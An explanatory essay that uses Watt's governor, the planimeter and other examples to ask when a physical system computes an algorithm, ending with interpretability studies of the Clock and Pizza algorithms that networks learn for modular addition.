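Van Gelder also pointed out that correlation is not representation. *What else could it be?* gives the example of ice cream consumption, which correlates with accidental deaths but does not represent them. Bechtel agrees, which is why his account requires a user. Van Gelder added that even the correlation fails when the speed changes suddenly, because the arms lag behind, but Bechtel thinks a representation can be late or wrong. He cites the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who held that a state can represent something without ever correlating with it. For example, an alarm designed to detect radiation leaks would still represent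 leaks if it had only ever given false alarms.

Van Gelder's deepest reason for denying that the arm angle represents the engine's speed is that the two continuously determine each other's behaviour. A weather report doesn't change the weather, but the arm angle changes the speed it supposedly represents. He concluded that "standing for" is too simple a relation to describe this interaction, and that we need the mathematics of coupled systems. Bechtel argues that a state can stand in for something and also help to change it. A car's speedometer supports his view, since its reading still represents the car's speed even though the driver uses it to adjust that speed.

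Bechtel has the stronger argument, given his definition. If a separate motor turns the spindle fast while the engine runs slowly, the arms rise and wrongly close the valve. This can naturally be described as the valve relying on false information about the engine's speed. But the definition is broad enough to include the position of the rod between the arms and the valve, which also carries information about the speed that the valve relies on. In *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a blogger who had long favoured van Gelder's argument concedes that Bechtel may be right about the governor, but points out that patterns of light and sound outside an animal's body seem to meet the same definition.

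Even if the arm angle is a representation, the governor still lacks steps. Bechtel divides it into three components that work on different principles, all at the same time. Steam pressure and load determine the engine's speed, rotation determines the arm angle, and the linkage determines the valve opening. He compares this to fermentation, which biochemists explain by identifying separate reactions, although some reactions use up what others produce. Van Gelder denied that the governor divides into task-performing parts at all, a claim Bechtel takes up in a companion paper, *Dynamics and Decomposition*. But none of Bechtel's three components compares the engine's speed with a desired speed or calculates a change in pressure. If he is right, Watt's governor represents speed but does not follow the computational governor's procedure.

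### Satisfying a function and computing it

The philosopher Robert Cummins distinguished between *satisfying* a function and *computing* it. A system satisfies a function if its inputs and outputs are paired as the function pairs them. To compute the function, it must get from input to output by executing the steps of a program. A stone dropped from a tower satisfies the formula that gives the distance fallen as half of g times the time squared, but it doesn't execute a step that squares the time. By this standard, the planimeter satisfies the function from outlines to areas, and the governor, once its arms have settled, satisfies the function from speeds to angles. Unlike the computational governor, neither device computes its function.

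A program is built from basic operations that the machine performs without breaking them into further steps. Measuring an area with a planimeter can be one of these operations. A surveyor who traces a lake, traces an island in it and subtracts the second area from the first is following a three-step algorithm, and the planimeter carries out the first two steps. Each area takes the surveyor one step, though a program that works from lengths would need several.

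Gualtiero Piccinini's *mechanistic account* of computation, which Hutto and colleagues describe, doesn't require representations. A computing system is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate *vehicles*, meaning states that can take different values, according to rules, which are just pairings of inputs with outputs. The rules must depend only on differences between parts of the vehicles, not on what the vehicles are made of. For example, an abacus can add numbers with beads, and an electronic calculator can add the same numbers with voltages. The account excludes pool tables, and it also excludes stomachs, because digestion needs particular chemicals.

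The governor probably fails this test as well. Its function is to control the steam that reaches an engine, and beads going through the same pattern of changes would not do that. An engineer could replace the arms with a circuit that used a voltage instead of an angle, but the circuit would still have to control steam. The planimeter is harder to classify. It produces a number, as could an electronic tablet that recorded the path of a pen. But the planimeter must touch an actual outline, so one could call it a measuring instrument, like a thermometer. Hutto and colleagues criticise the account itself, because they do not see how a physical process could manipulate vehicles defined without reference to any physical medium.

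The table shows whether each device computes under each definition. Most of the planimeter answers are inferences from the definitions, because this debate has mainly been about the governor.

| Definition | What computing requires | Governor | Planimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gelder | Representations manipulated in steps | No | No |
| Churchland and Sejnowski | Physical states that cause one another | Yes | Yes |
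| Analogue computation | Continuous quantities that obey the equations of a problem | Disputed | Yes |
| Cummins | Executing the steps of a program | No | No |
| Piccinini | The function of manipulating vehicles by rules that ignore the medium | Probably not | Arguable |

People who give different answers in this table can agree about every movement of the arms and the wheel.

### Describing the governor as minimising an error

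Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, apply the theory of *active inference* to the governor. According to this theory, a creature has a model that predicts its sensory input, and it reduces its prediction errors by changing its estimates (perception) or the world (action). They treat the governor as having a model of a steam engine, and derive equations in which its "perception" and "action" reduce prediction error. So the governor, van Gelder's example of a system that works without representations, can also be described as predicting an engine's behaviour.

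"Predictions in the Eye of the Beholder" describes the Watt governor as minimising prediction error using a model of the steam engine, but suggests that this model may be only an implicit description used by an observer, not something the governor contains. The paper also warns that virtually any system can be described as minimising prediction error, so predictive processing may explain little about thought, though it can still be a useful mathematical tool.

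Van Gelder's equation allows a simpler example of the same problem, with an algorithm that researchers often attribute to neural networks. Let the spindle turn at a constant speed, and define a quantity V that depends on the arm angle:

V(θ) = −(g/l) cos θ − ½ (nω)² sin² θ

The slope of V, which is how fast V increases as the arm rises, is

dV/dθ = (g/l) sin θ − (nω)² cos θ sin θ

These are the gravity and rotation terms of van Gelder's equation with their signs reversed, so we can rewrite the equation as

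d²θ/dt² = −dV/dθ − r (dθ/dt)

If there is a lot of friction at the hinge, the acceleration on the left soon becomes negligible, which leaves

dθ/dt ≈ −(1/r) dV/dθ

The arm moves in whichever direction reduces V, and faster where the slope is steeper. During a short time Δt, its angle changes by about −(Δt/r) times the slope. Gradient descent follows the same rule, working out the slope and then moving a small distance downhill in proportion to it. In our example, V is −32.7 when the arm hangs straight down and −37.6 at 54 degrees, where V is lowest and the arm settles.

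This description is accurate about where the arm goes, and part of it corresponds to something physical, since the slope reflects the combined turning effect of gravity and rotation on the arm. But gradient descent is a series of steps, and the governor does not determine how long a step lasts. We can divide one second of movement into 100 steps or 1,000, and the arm will move in the same way, so the steps come from the description. A digital controller programmed to perform gradient descent would take a definite number of steps.

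Labels can create a similar problem even in a device that works in steps. Hutto and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Mark Sprevak, a circuit with two inputs that outputs 5 volts only if both inputs are 5 volts. If 5 volts means "true" and 0 volts means "false", the circuit computes AND, because its output is true only when both inputs are true. If we swap the labels, it computes OR, because its output is true when at least one input is. Sprevak concluded that which function the circuit computes depends on what the voltages represent. The maker of a circuit can decide what its voltages mean, but nobody does this for the activations inside a trained network.

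### Causes in the governor

An equation that fits a device also leaves open which quantity causes which. Weinberger illustrates this with the gas law, PV = kT, which relates pressure, volume and temperature. If the gas is in a sealed container in a heat bath, the container fixes the volume and the bath fixes the temperature, and volume and temperature together cause the pressure. If the container has a movable piston, pressure and temperature cause the volume instead. The same equation holds in both cases, so working out the causes also requires knowing which quantities the set-up fixes from outside.

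Weinberger corrects a common account of what the governor does, using a method that Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon developed for systems that change over time. Since the engine's speed varies with its load, he thinks it is better to say that the governor matches the supply of steam to the engine's changing needs than that it keeps the speed constant. A researcher who believed that the governor holds the engine at an exact speed might search inside it for the part that stores this speed, but Weinberger argues that the governor's feedback loop cannot hold an exact value.

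His analysis also shows a limit of interventions, which can confirm a causal link while stopping the governor from doing its job. A standard intervention sets a quantity from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. If an engineer fixes the engine's speed this way, the arms will still respond to it, so the engineer can confirm that speed affects the arms' angle. But connecting another loom will no longer slow the engine, so the arms will not sink and the valve will not let in more steam.

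This problem is less serious for a layered network, because activations pass in one direction from input to output. It can return when a language model writes a text, since each word it produces becomes part of its next input. Forcing the model to produce a particular word would break this feedback loop, much as fixing the engine's speed does.

### What carries over to networks

A neural network running on a digital computer computes by every definition in the table except the analogue one, which requires continuously varying quantities. The computer calculates *matrix products*, the multiplications and additions between one layer and the next, in definite steps, using stored numbers that stand for the activations and weights. Nobody in the debate about the governor would deny that this is computing. The open question is whether a network that carries out these products also carries out a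 named algorithm, such as adding one and then doubling.

The governor and the planimeter are relevant to that question whether or not they compute. Eliasmith lists three morals that van Gelder drew from the governor. One is that fundamentally different kinds of system can do the same task. Eliasmith doesn't dispute this moral but objects that it wasn't new, because symbolic programs and neural networks already modelled similar mental tasks in different ways. The moral also holds among digital computers. The computer that solves van Gelder's equation and moves the valve accordingly certainly computes, but it never measures the steam pressure or compares the engine's speed with a desired speed.

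Van Gelder's objection that the governor has no steps does not apply to a network, whose layers run one after another. Researchers still have to find out whether those steps correspond to the steps of the named algorithm. Several layers may carry out one step, or one layer may carry out several.

The governor also had a designer, who put the arms there to respond to speed, whereas nobody puts a unit into a trained network to hold x+1. Bechtel allows that selection can give a state its function, as evolution does in animals, and training is a kind of selection. But training adjusts weights to reduce errors in the output, so we can't infer from it what any particular activation stands for. On Bechtel's account, researchers would need to find later parts of the network that use some activations as x+1 before claiming that those activations represent it. Recovering x+1 from the activations with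 a probe would establish only a correlation, which van Gelder and Bechtel agree is not enough for representation.

The governor has a few parts, while a large network has billions of weights, so the network could contain parts that closely follow a textbook procedure even though the governor and the planimeter do not. Eliasmith objects that van Gelder gives no formal way to decide whether a brain is relevantly similar to a governor, and the same objection applies to comparing a network with one. Mitchell's *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, a commentary on van Gelder's later work, argues that the important question is how information-processing structures can emerge in complex systems that change over time. For a trained network, this means looking for such structures instead of assuming that they are present or absent.

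Suppose a network receives the coordinates of a rectangle's four corners and outputs its area. It might find the lengths of two sides and multiply them. Or it might go round the outline, as the planimeter does. For each side from (x₁, y₁) to (x₂, y₂), it would calculate x₁y₂ − x₂y₁, then add the four results and halve the total. For a 5 cm square with its bottom left corner at (0, 0), the four results are 0, 25, 25 and 0, which give an area of 25. If the square moves 3 cm to the right, they become 0, 40, 25 and −15, which give the same area. The side lengths used in the first procedure are 5 and 5 in both places. The network's matrix products count as computation even if it follows neither procedure.

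## What matching inputs and outputs can and cannot show

A network that outputs the areas of rectangles could multiply two side lengths, or it could go round the outline as the planimeter does. Suppose researchers test it on a thousand rectangles, find every answer correct, and conclude that it multiplies side lengths. Their argument has this form:

1. If the network multiplies side lengths, it outputs correct areas.
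2. The network outputs correct areas.
3. Therefore, the network multiplies side lengths.

Both premises are true, but they don't guarantee the conclusion, because a network that goes round the outline also outputs correct areas. Logicians call this error *affirming the consequent*.

In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) find the same pattern in research that uses neural networks as models of the brain. Researchers compare a network's answers with people's answers, or its activations with brain scans, and some conclude from a good match that the network does what the brain does. The argument would be valid if its first premise were reversed, so that any model that matches human data does what humans do. But Guest and Martin suggest that nobody would accept this premise if it were stated openly. For example, a clockwork clock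 and a digital clock can have identical faces and show the same time but work differently, so you can't learn how one works by opening the other.

Few scientists would claim that their data prove a conclusion deductively. Guest and Martin themselves do not recommend deductive rules for questions that call for weighing evidence. It is therefore fairer to judge the researchers' argument by how much a match supports one algorithm over another.

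### Weighing two algorithms against each other

The answer depends on how probable the evidence would be under each algorithm. For two algorithms A and B, probability theory gives the rule

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under A ÷ probability of the evidence under B)

The ratio in brackets is called the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose algorithm A goes round the outline, algorithm B multiplies side lengths, and researchers start with even odds, 1 to 1. Both algorithms give correct areas, so the probability of a thousand correct answers is close to 1 under each. The ratio is therefore 1, and the odds would stay even after another million correct answers.

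Correct answers do count against some other candidates, such as guessing. A network that guessed a whole number between 1 and 100 would be right about once in a hundred tries, so each correct answer multiplies the odds against guessing by about 100. Matching outputs can therefore be very strong evidence that a network has some way of computing areas without showing which of two ways it uses.

The network's mistakes are more useful here. Suppose it makes a 1% error in one multiplication while finding the area of a 5 cm square whose bottom left corner is at (0, 0). If it multiplies side lengths, it outputs 25.25 instead of 25. If it goes round the outline, one of its four results changes from 25 to 25.25, and after halving the total it outputs about 25.1. If the square is 300 cm further to the right, the side lengths are still 5 and 5, so the same error still gives 25.25. But the four results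 for the outline are now 0, 1,525, 25 and −1,500, and a 1% error in the 1,525 gives an area of about 32.6.

Suppose the network's errors grow as rectangles move away from the origin. Researchers might judge that this pattern has a probability of 0.9 if the network goes round the outline and 0.1 if it multiplies side lengths. The likelihood ratio is then 9, and even odds become 9 to 1 in favour of the outline method. Running the same test again would not multiply the odds by another 9, because a network with fixed weights normally makes the same errors on the same inputs.

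The starting odds matter as well. Someone who had thought the outline method 99 times less likely than the alternative would now think it 11 times less likely. And odds of 9 to 1 amount to a probability of 90% only if there are no other candidates. Suppose a colleague suggests that the network might multiply side lengths but measure the sides of distant rectangles badly, because it saw few of them in training. If this would also produce the error pattern with a probability of 0.9, and all three candidates started out equally likely, the probability of the outline method falls to 47%, even though the network's behaviour hasn't changed. The two versions of multiplying side lengths share the other 53%.

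### Agreement on the tested inputs

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a machine by choosing its inputs and watching its outputs, without opening it. His machines have a finite number of internal states. The current state determines the output, and the current state and the input together determine the next state. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on such a machine, some other machine would have given the same outputs, although a further experiment could tell the two apart. For example, if a lamp stays off while the experimenter presses a button 1,000 times, the machine may never light the lamp, or it may count the presses and light it on the 1,001st.

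Moore's result depends on allowing machines of any size. Counting to 1,001 takes more than 1,000 states. If the experimenter knows that the machine has at most 1,000, then 1,000 presses must have returned it to an earlier state. With only one button to press, it will then repeat itself, so a lamp that is still dark will never light. Moore showed that an experimenter who knows a limit on the number of states can identify the machine, provided that it can get from any state to any other and that no smaller machine behaves the same way. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with*, experiments can decipher a great part of such automata.

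However, the condition about smaller machines assumes away part of the problem. A machine that alternates between two states, with the lamp off in both, behaves exactly like a one-state machine whose lamp is always off. Moore's experimenter can rule out the two-state machine only by assumption.

The simplest alternative to an algorithm is usually a table of stored answers. The philosopher Ned Block described a table that could hold a conversation in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the view that anything able to reply sensibly to whatever one types is intelligent. He imagined programmers listing every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which at least one party makes sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the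 machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and continues this way until the hour is up.

Block thought his machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had worked out all its replies in advance. He compared it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. The man would play excellent moves in both games without having worked out any of them.

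*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, attributes the machine's fault to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. That dispute is about what intelligence is. Whichever side is right, Block's example is relevant to algorithms because the machine finds its replies by searching a list, and a judge who reads only the replies may not be able to tell.

Another reply is that such a machine could not exist. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) introduces a paper arguing that no memorising machine can pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by their typed replies. If the judge has 20 turns and chooses each time from only 10,000 sentences, the machine needs a stored reply for each of 10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ sequences, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

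The size of the table is also a useful check on networks that do arithmetic. There are 100 two-digit numbers from 00 to 99, so a table of the sums of any two needs 100 × 100, or 10⁴, entries, which a small network could store. A table for two 20-digit numbers needs 10²⁰ × 10²⁰, or 10⁴⁰. If a network with a trillion weights stored one sum per weight, it would hold 10¹² sums, and a randomly chosen sum would have a 1 in 10²⁸ chance of being among them. A few correct answers to randomly chosen 20-digit sums are therefore enough to dismiss the idea that the network looks up whole sums.

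This argument does not rule out smaller tables used as part of a procedure. Someone who adds in columns, as children learn at school, can add numbers of any length using only 200 stored results, two for each pair of digits (one with a carried 1 and one without).

The number of possible sums also limits testing. At a billion sums a second, checking all 10⁴⁰ would take about 3 × 10²³ years. Checking all 10⁴ sums of two-digit numbers would take almost no time, but a network could have memorised those. So researchers usually cannot both check every input and rule out a memorised table.

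### Agreement on every input

Even if researchers proved mathematically that a network's outputs were correct for every possible input, they would know which function it computes but not which algorithm it uses. For example, they could not tell whether it doubles x and then adds 2, or adds 1 to x and then doubles the result. Researchers have trained networks that do the same arithmetic correctly by different internal methods.

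In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, the psychologist John Anderson (1978) gave a general recipe for constructing such rivals. He was writing about a dispute over what people have in their heads when they picture something. One side held that they store something like a picture, and the other that they store *propositions*, abstract statements that can be true or false, such as that a certain line is vertical. Anderson argued that behaviour alone cannot settle the dispute, because an experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that use it, and a theorist can compensate for a different representation by assuming different processes.

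In his scheme, a theory of the mind has three processes. E encodes a stimulus as an internal representation, T transforms one representation into another, and D decodes a representation into a response. Now suppose that f translates every representation in the first theory into one in a rival theory, never giving two representations the same translation, and that f⁻¹ translates back. The rival theory can then use these processes, reading each line from right to left:

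- encoding: E* = f · E
- transformation: T* = f · T · f⁻¹
- decoding: D* = D · f⁻¹

When the rival theory's steps run one after another, each f⁻¹ undoes the f before it, so every stimulus leads to the same response as in the original theory.

The recipe also works on our two small algorithms. In 2x+2, encoding doubles the input and decoding adds two, with no transformation in between. Let f halve a number and add one, so that f⁻¹ subtracts one and then doubles. The rival's encoding turns x into 2x and then into x+1. Its decoding subtracts one, doubles, and adds two, which has the same effect as doubling. The rival therefore simplifies to adding one and then doubling, which is 2(x+1).

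Anderson illustrated this with an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people decided whether a tilted letter was normal or a mirror image. They took longer when the letter was further from upright, which seems to suggest that they turned a picture of it in their minds. In Anderson's picture model, the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and rotates it in small steps until it is upright. In his propositional model, the mind stores a list of lines, lengths and angles, and changes the number for the letter's orientation in small steps. If each step is 5 degrees, a letter tilted by 90 degrees takes 18 steps in either model. Anderson thought changing an angle slowly was no more arbitrary than rotating a picture slowly.

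Psychologists had no detailed model, based on either pictures or propositions, that fitted all the existing results. He thought finding one was a more worthwhile goal than deciding between the two.

### Timing and memory

Two theories that predict the same answers might still differ in how long they predict those answers will take. Where the original theory's process needs only the operation T, the process in Anderson's rival theory may need f⁻¹, T and f. To guarantee that the rival could match the original's timing, Anderson assumed that its process could do each operation faster. He conceded that knowledge of the brain might rule this out, but psychologists did not have that knowledge.

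Critics thought he had proved less than he claimed. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, rejected the assumption that there is a reversible translation between the corresponding states of rival theories. He argued that a difference in representation can affect performance qualitatively, and that picture-like theories of imagery seem to involve such differences.

Pylyshyn also rejected Anderson's conclusion. He defended *relative complexity evidence*, which Buller reports is the main kind of evidence for choosing between programs with the same outputs. Such evidence shows which inputs take a system more work than others. For example, Euclid's algorithm and a countdown method both find the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. Euclid's algorithm divides the larger number by the smaller, replaces the larger with the remainder, and repeats until nothing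 is left over. The countdown method tries the smaller number, then each number below it in turn, until one divides both. They always give the same answer, but the amount of work they take varies differently from input to input.

| Numbers | Answer | Divisions in Euclid's algorithm | Numbers tried in the countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 500 | 500 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 and 999 | 1 | 2 | 999 |
| 987 and 610 | 1 | 14 | 610 |

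A machine that uses Euclid's algorithm should take longer over 987 and 610 than over 1,000 and 999, and a machine that counts down should do the opposite. Someone with a stopwatch could tell them apart without knowing how fast either machine carries out a step.

A defender of the countdown could reply that the machine is very fast and adds delays that make its timing look like Euclid's. This is possible, but the only reason to suppose it is to save the theory. Pylyshyn's demand for independent evidence about a machine's basic operations is meant to block this kind of reply. Anderson accepted that a theory can be rejected in favour of a simpler one that explains the same data, but he did not think simplicity had settled the debate about imagery.

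Even so, timing can mislead people who consider only one explanation. When people hold a short list of digits in memory and decide whether a new digit was on it, they take longer if the list is longer. They could be checking the list *serially*, one item after another, but the psychologist James Townsend showed that a *parallel* process, which checks all the items at once, can predict the same times.

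For example, suppose a serial process checks four items one at a time, and each check takes 50 milliseconds on average, for an average total of 200. Suppose also that a running check is equally likely to finish in any given millisecond, however long it has been running. A parallel process with the same total capacity runs all four checks at once, each at a quarter of the speed, so each would take 200 milliseconds on average if it stayed at that speed. The first of the four finishes after 50 milliseconds on average. The remaining checks then share the freed capacity, so each later finish takes another 50 milliseconds on average, and the last check finishes after an average of 200, as in the serial process. Under these assumptions, the two processes have the same distribution of total times as well as the same average.

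Nevertheless, Townsend (1990) held in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* that researchers can and should distinguish serial and parallel processing. *Comparing parallel and serial models* gives conditions under which average times are enough to do this. The time for a check must differ between matching and non-matching items, and between positions in the display. In two experiments with five participants, a serial model that stopped as soon as it had the answer fitted the averages better than a parallel model with a fixed, limited capacity. This counts against that parallel model, but others could still fit.

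A 1995 method by Townsend and Nozawa instead compares the effects of slowing two checks separately and together. Suppose each check normally takes exactly 100 milliseconds, the experimenter can slow either to 150, and the person must finish both. In a serial process, slowing one check raises the total from 200 to 250, and slowing both raises it to 300. In a parallel process whose checks do not share capacity, slowing one raises the total from 100 to 150, and slowing the other as well makes no further difference. The experiment can distinguish the two processes because the experimenter chose conditions in which they would take different times.

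Running time is less informative for a plain layered network, which does the same number of multiplications for every input and so takes as long on 987 and 610 as on 1,000 and 999. The difference may show up in its errors instead, because a network with too few layers for a long procedure will probably do worse on the inputs that need the most steps. If a language model writes out its working before answering, researchers can also compare the length of the working across inputs, though they would have to check that the model relies on it.

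Limits on memory can show up as errors too. Suppose two machines add up a list of numbers, one by keeping a running total and the other by storing every number until the list ends. They give the same answers for short lists, but if the second has room for only 100 numbers, it will fail on a list of 101. A sudden drop in a network's accuracy at a certain length would be evidence that it stores the items, although it could also mean the training examples stopped at that length.

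Researchers who study networks also have knowledge that Anderson's psychologists lacked. They know how many layers a network has and what each can do, so they cannot assume that the network performs extra operations whenever a theory needs them. This rules out some rivals, but not those such as the one Anderson's recipe produced from 2x+2, which needs exactly as many steps as the original.

### Refuting an algorithm

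Wrong outputs support a stronger argument than correct ones. A network that carries out 2(x+1) exactly outputs 8 for an input of 3, so a network that outputs 9 for that input does not carry out 2(x+1) exactly. This argument is valid whether or not researchers have thought of every alternative.

Researchers usually claim that a network carries out an algorithm approximately, which makes the claim harder to refute. Guest and Martin describe how this happens with models of vision. Changing a photograph in a way people cannot see may lead a network to classify a panda as a gibbon. Researchers who took the network's successes as evidence that it sees as people do seldom count such failures against that claim. They more often conclude that the network needs different training or an extra mechanism.

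Modifying a theory after a failure can be reasonable, and Anderson recommended it for theories that already explain a good deal. But if a claim can be modified to fit any result, its successes don't support it. Guest and Martin quote the psychologist Dominic Massaro, who complained in 1988 that a single network model could simulate results that imply mutually exclusive psychological processes. In terms of the likelihood ratio, fitting the result that occurred doesn't support a model that would have fitted either result equally well.

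A claim about an algorithm is testable only if it specifies which inputs it covers and how large an error it allows. For example, the claim "This network computes 2(x+1) to within 0.1 for inputs up to 100" is false if the network outputs 8.8 for an input of 3. An output of 300 for an input of 120 would not refute it, because the claim doesn't cover that input.

Behaviour can refute many kinds of candidate in this way. A machine that answers random 20-digit sums correctly is not looking up whole sums in a table, and a machine that is quicker with 1,000 and 999 than with 987 and 610 is not running a plain countdown. Anderson pointed out that refuting a model also refutes every model that makes the same predictions. For example, an output of 9 for an input of 3 rules out 2x+2, 2(x+1) and every other exact procedure for that function, including those nobody has thought of.

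## Networks that learn addition in different ways

Modular addition has become a standard test case for claims about algorithms inside neural networks. It has few enough inputs for researchers to check every answer, so they can know exactly which function a network computes and focus on how it computes it. Several groups have analysed networks that add correctly, and they disagree about how many algorithms those networks use.

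### The Clock algorithm

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In general, a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and kept the rest for testing. The network quickly memorised its training examples, but its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training set, a delayed improvement that researchers call *grokking*. Memorised sums could not have produced this accuracy, because even reusing the answer to 5 + 7 for 7 + 5 would have covered only about 30% of the unseen pairs.

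Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. This procedure later got the name *Clock*. It places the numbers from 0 to p − 1 on a circle, with an angle of w = 360° × k/p between each number and the next. The whole number k is the *frequency*. An ordinary clock has p = 12 and k = 1, so w is 30°. The steps are:

1. Represent a by the point (cos wa, sin wa) and b by the point (cos wb, sin wb).
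2. Multiply the coordinates to get the point at the angle of a + b:
   cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
   sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb
3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc, which equals cos w(a+b−c).

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. For 10 + 3 modulo 12, the angles 300° and 90° add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

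With p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so a little noise could make the network give the wrong answer. The network avoids this by adding up the scores from several frequencies, mainly 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

### The evidence for the Clock

Nanda and colleagues looked inside the network instead of relying on its correct answers. They began with its *embedding*, the list of activations it uses to represent each number, and applied a Fourier transform to break it into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, and later parts of the network used five of these. If the network had memorised the answers, the embedding should have been spread over many more frequencies.

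They also looked for the quantities in step 2. The network's final weights compute the scores from ten combinations of activations. Each combination closely followed cos w(a+b) or sin w(a+b) for one of the five frequencies, and that function accounted for 93% to 98% of the combination's variation. The formula in step 3, with one fitted coefficient for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the roughly 1.4 million scores.

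Finally, they changed the network and measured its *loss*, a measure of error. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten combinations from the activations, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

This is much better evidence than matching outputs, because it shows that the network relies on the sine and cosine of w(a+b). It is weaker evidence of how the network computes them from a and b, which the Clock does by multiplying. Nanda and colleagues found that formulas containing products of sines and cosines fitted 433 of the 512 units in the layer after attention, but they fitted the activations after each unit had replaced negative totals with zero. That replacement creates such products even when the total is a plain sum, so the fit doesn't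 show that the network multiplied the embeddings beforehand.

### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary learned attention. In the other, they fixed the attention so that every position always counted equally, which means that the attention layer can add the embeddings of a and b but cannot multiply them. Both kinds learned to add perfectly. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the network with learned attention used the Clock, and that the one with fixed attention used a procedure nobody had described before. They named it *Pizza*:

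1. Represent a and b by points on a circle, as in the Clock.
2. Average the two points to find the midpoint between them, and use absolute values to turn the midpoint into two numbers, α and β.
3. Give each candidate answer c the score α cos wc + β sin wc.

The midpoint lies inside the circle, at

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The midpoint's direction depends on a + b, and its distance from the centre depends on a − b. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre. For example, 10 + 3 and 6 + 7 both equal 1 modulo 12. The midpoint for 10 and 3 lies at 15°, and the midpoint for 6 and 7 lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. The algorithm needs absolute values because it has to treat these two directions as the same.

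If the midpoint is (x, y), one simple version of step 2 is

α = |x| − |y|
β = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2

For 10 + 3 modulo 12, the points are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1), so the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07). α is then about 0.18 and β is about 0.09. The answer 1 scores 0.21, compared with 0.18 for 0 and 0.17 for 2, so the algorithm narrowly outputs the correct answer. It never multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Zhong and colleagues found similar but more complicated versions of step 2 in trained networks.

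The two algorithms have these output formulas, of which the second is approximate because of how step 2 works:

Clock: cos w(a+b−c)
Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos w(a+b−c)

The additional factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It doesn't change which answer scores highest unless it is zero, but it changes how far that answer leads the others.

| Sum modulo 12 | Right answer | Its score in the Clock | Its score in the Pizza |
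|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the clock face, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, but 2 + 8 has a different answer from 1 + 7, so the Pizza algorithm can't solve either sum. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. A network can get round this by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

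### The tests that separated the two

Because the Pizza's scores depend on a − b, Zhong and colleagues grouped the pairs by their difference and divided the variation in the right answer's score within groups by its overall variation. They called this ratio *distance irrelevance*. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention, whose scores depended mostly on the difference, and 0.85 for the network with learned attention.

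Zhong and colleagues also measured how the scores respond to small changes in each embedding. The Pizza adds the two embeddings, so a small change to either has the same effect, whereas the Clock multiplies them, so the effect of changing a's embedding depends on b. For example, when the Clock computes 10 + 3 modulo 12, a small increase in the first coordinate of 10's embedding raises the score of the answer 1 by half that amount, while the same increase in the first coordinate of 3's embedding has no effect. The measured similarity between the two effects, which they called *gradient symmetricity*, was 99% with fixed attention and 33% with learned attention.

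In a further test, they left the network with only one circle at a time and compared its scores with both formulas. For the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. A researcher who had considered only the Clock might have taken 75% for a fairly good match.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) also warns that a good fit to the Clock formula doesn't rule out the Pizza formula. The Clock's waves explain 81% of the variation in made-up scores that follow the Pizza formula exactly, because the Pizza formula's additional factor averages 0.637 and its square averages 0.5, and 0.637² ÷ 0.5 is 0.81. It is therefore more useful to measure how much the Pizza formula explains that the Clock formula doesn't. In networks trained modulo 31 with several different learning rules, adding the Pizza formula explained at most another 0.12%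 of the variation, compared with 19% for the made-up Pizza scores.

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with attention partway between fixed and learned. Networks with little learned attention mostly behaved like the Pizza, and those with more behaved like the Clock, with a sharp change between the two. Wider networks needed more learned attention before they behaved like the Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that attention makes multiplication easier, because it multiplies information by shares that also depend on the input, and that it matters less in wider networks because their other layers are more capable.

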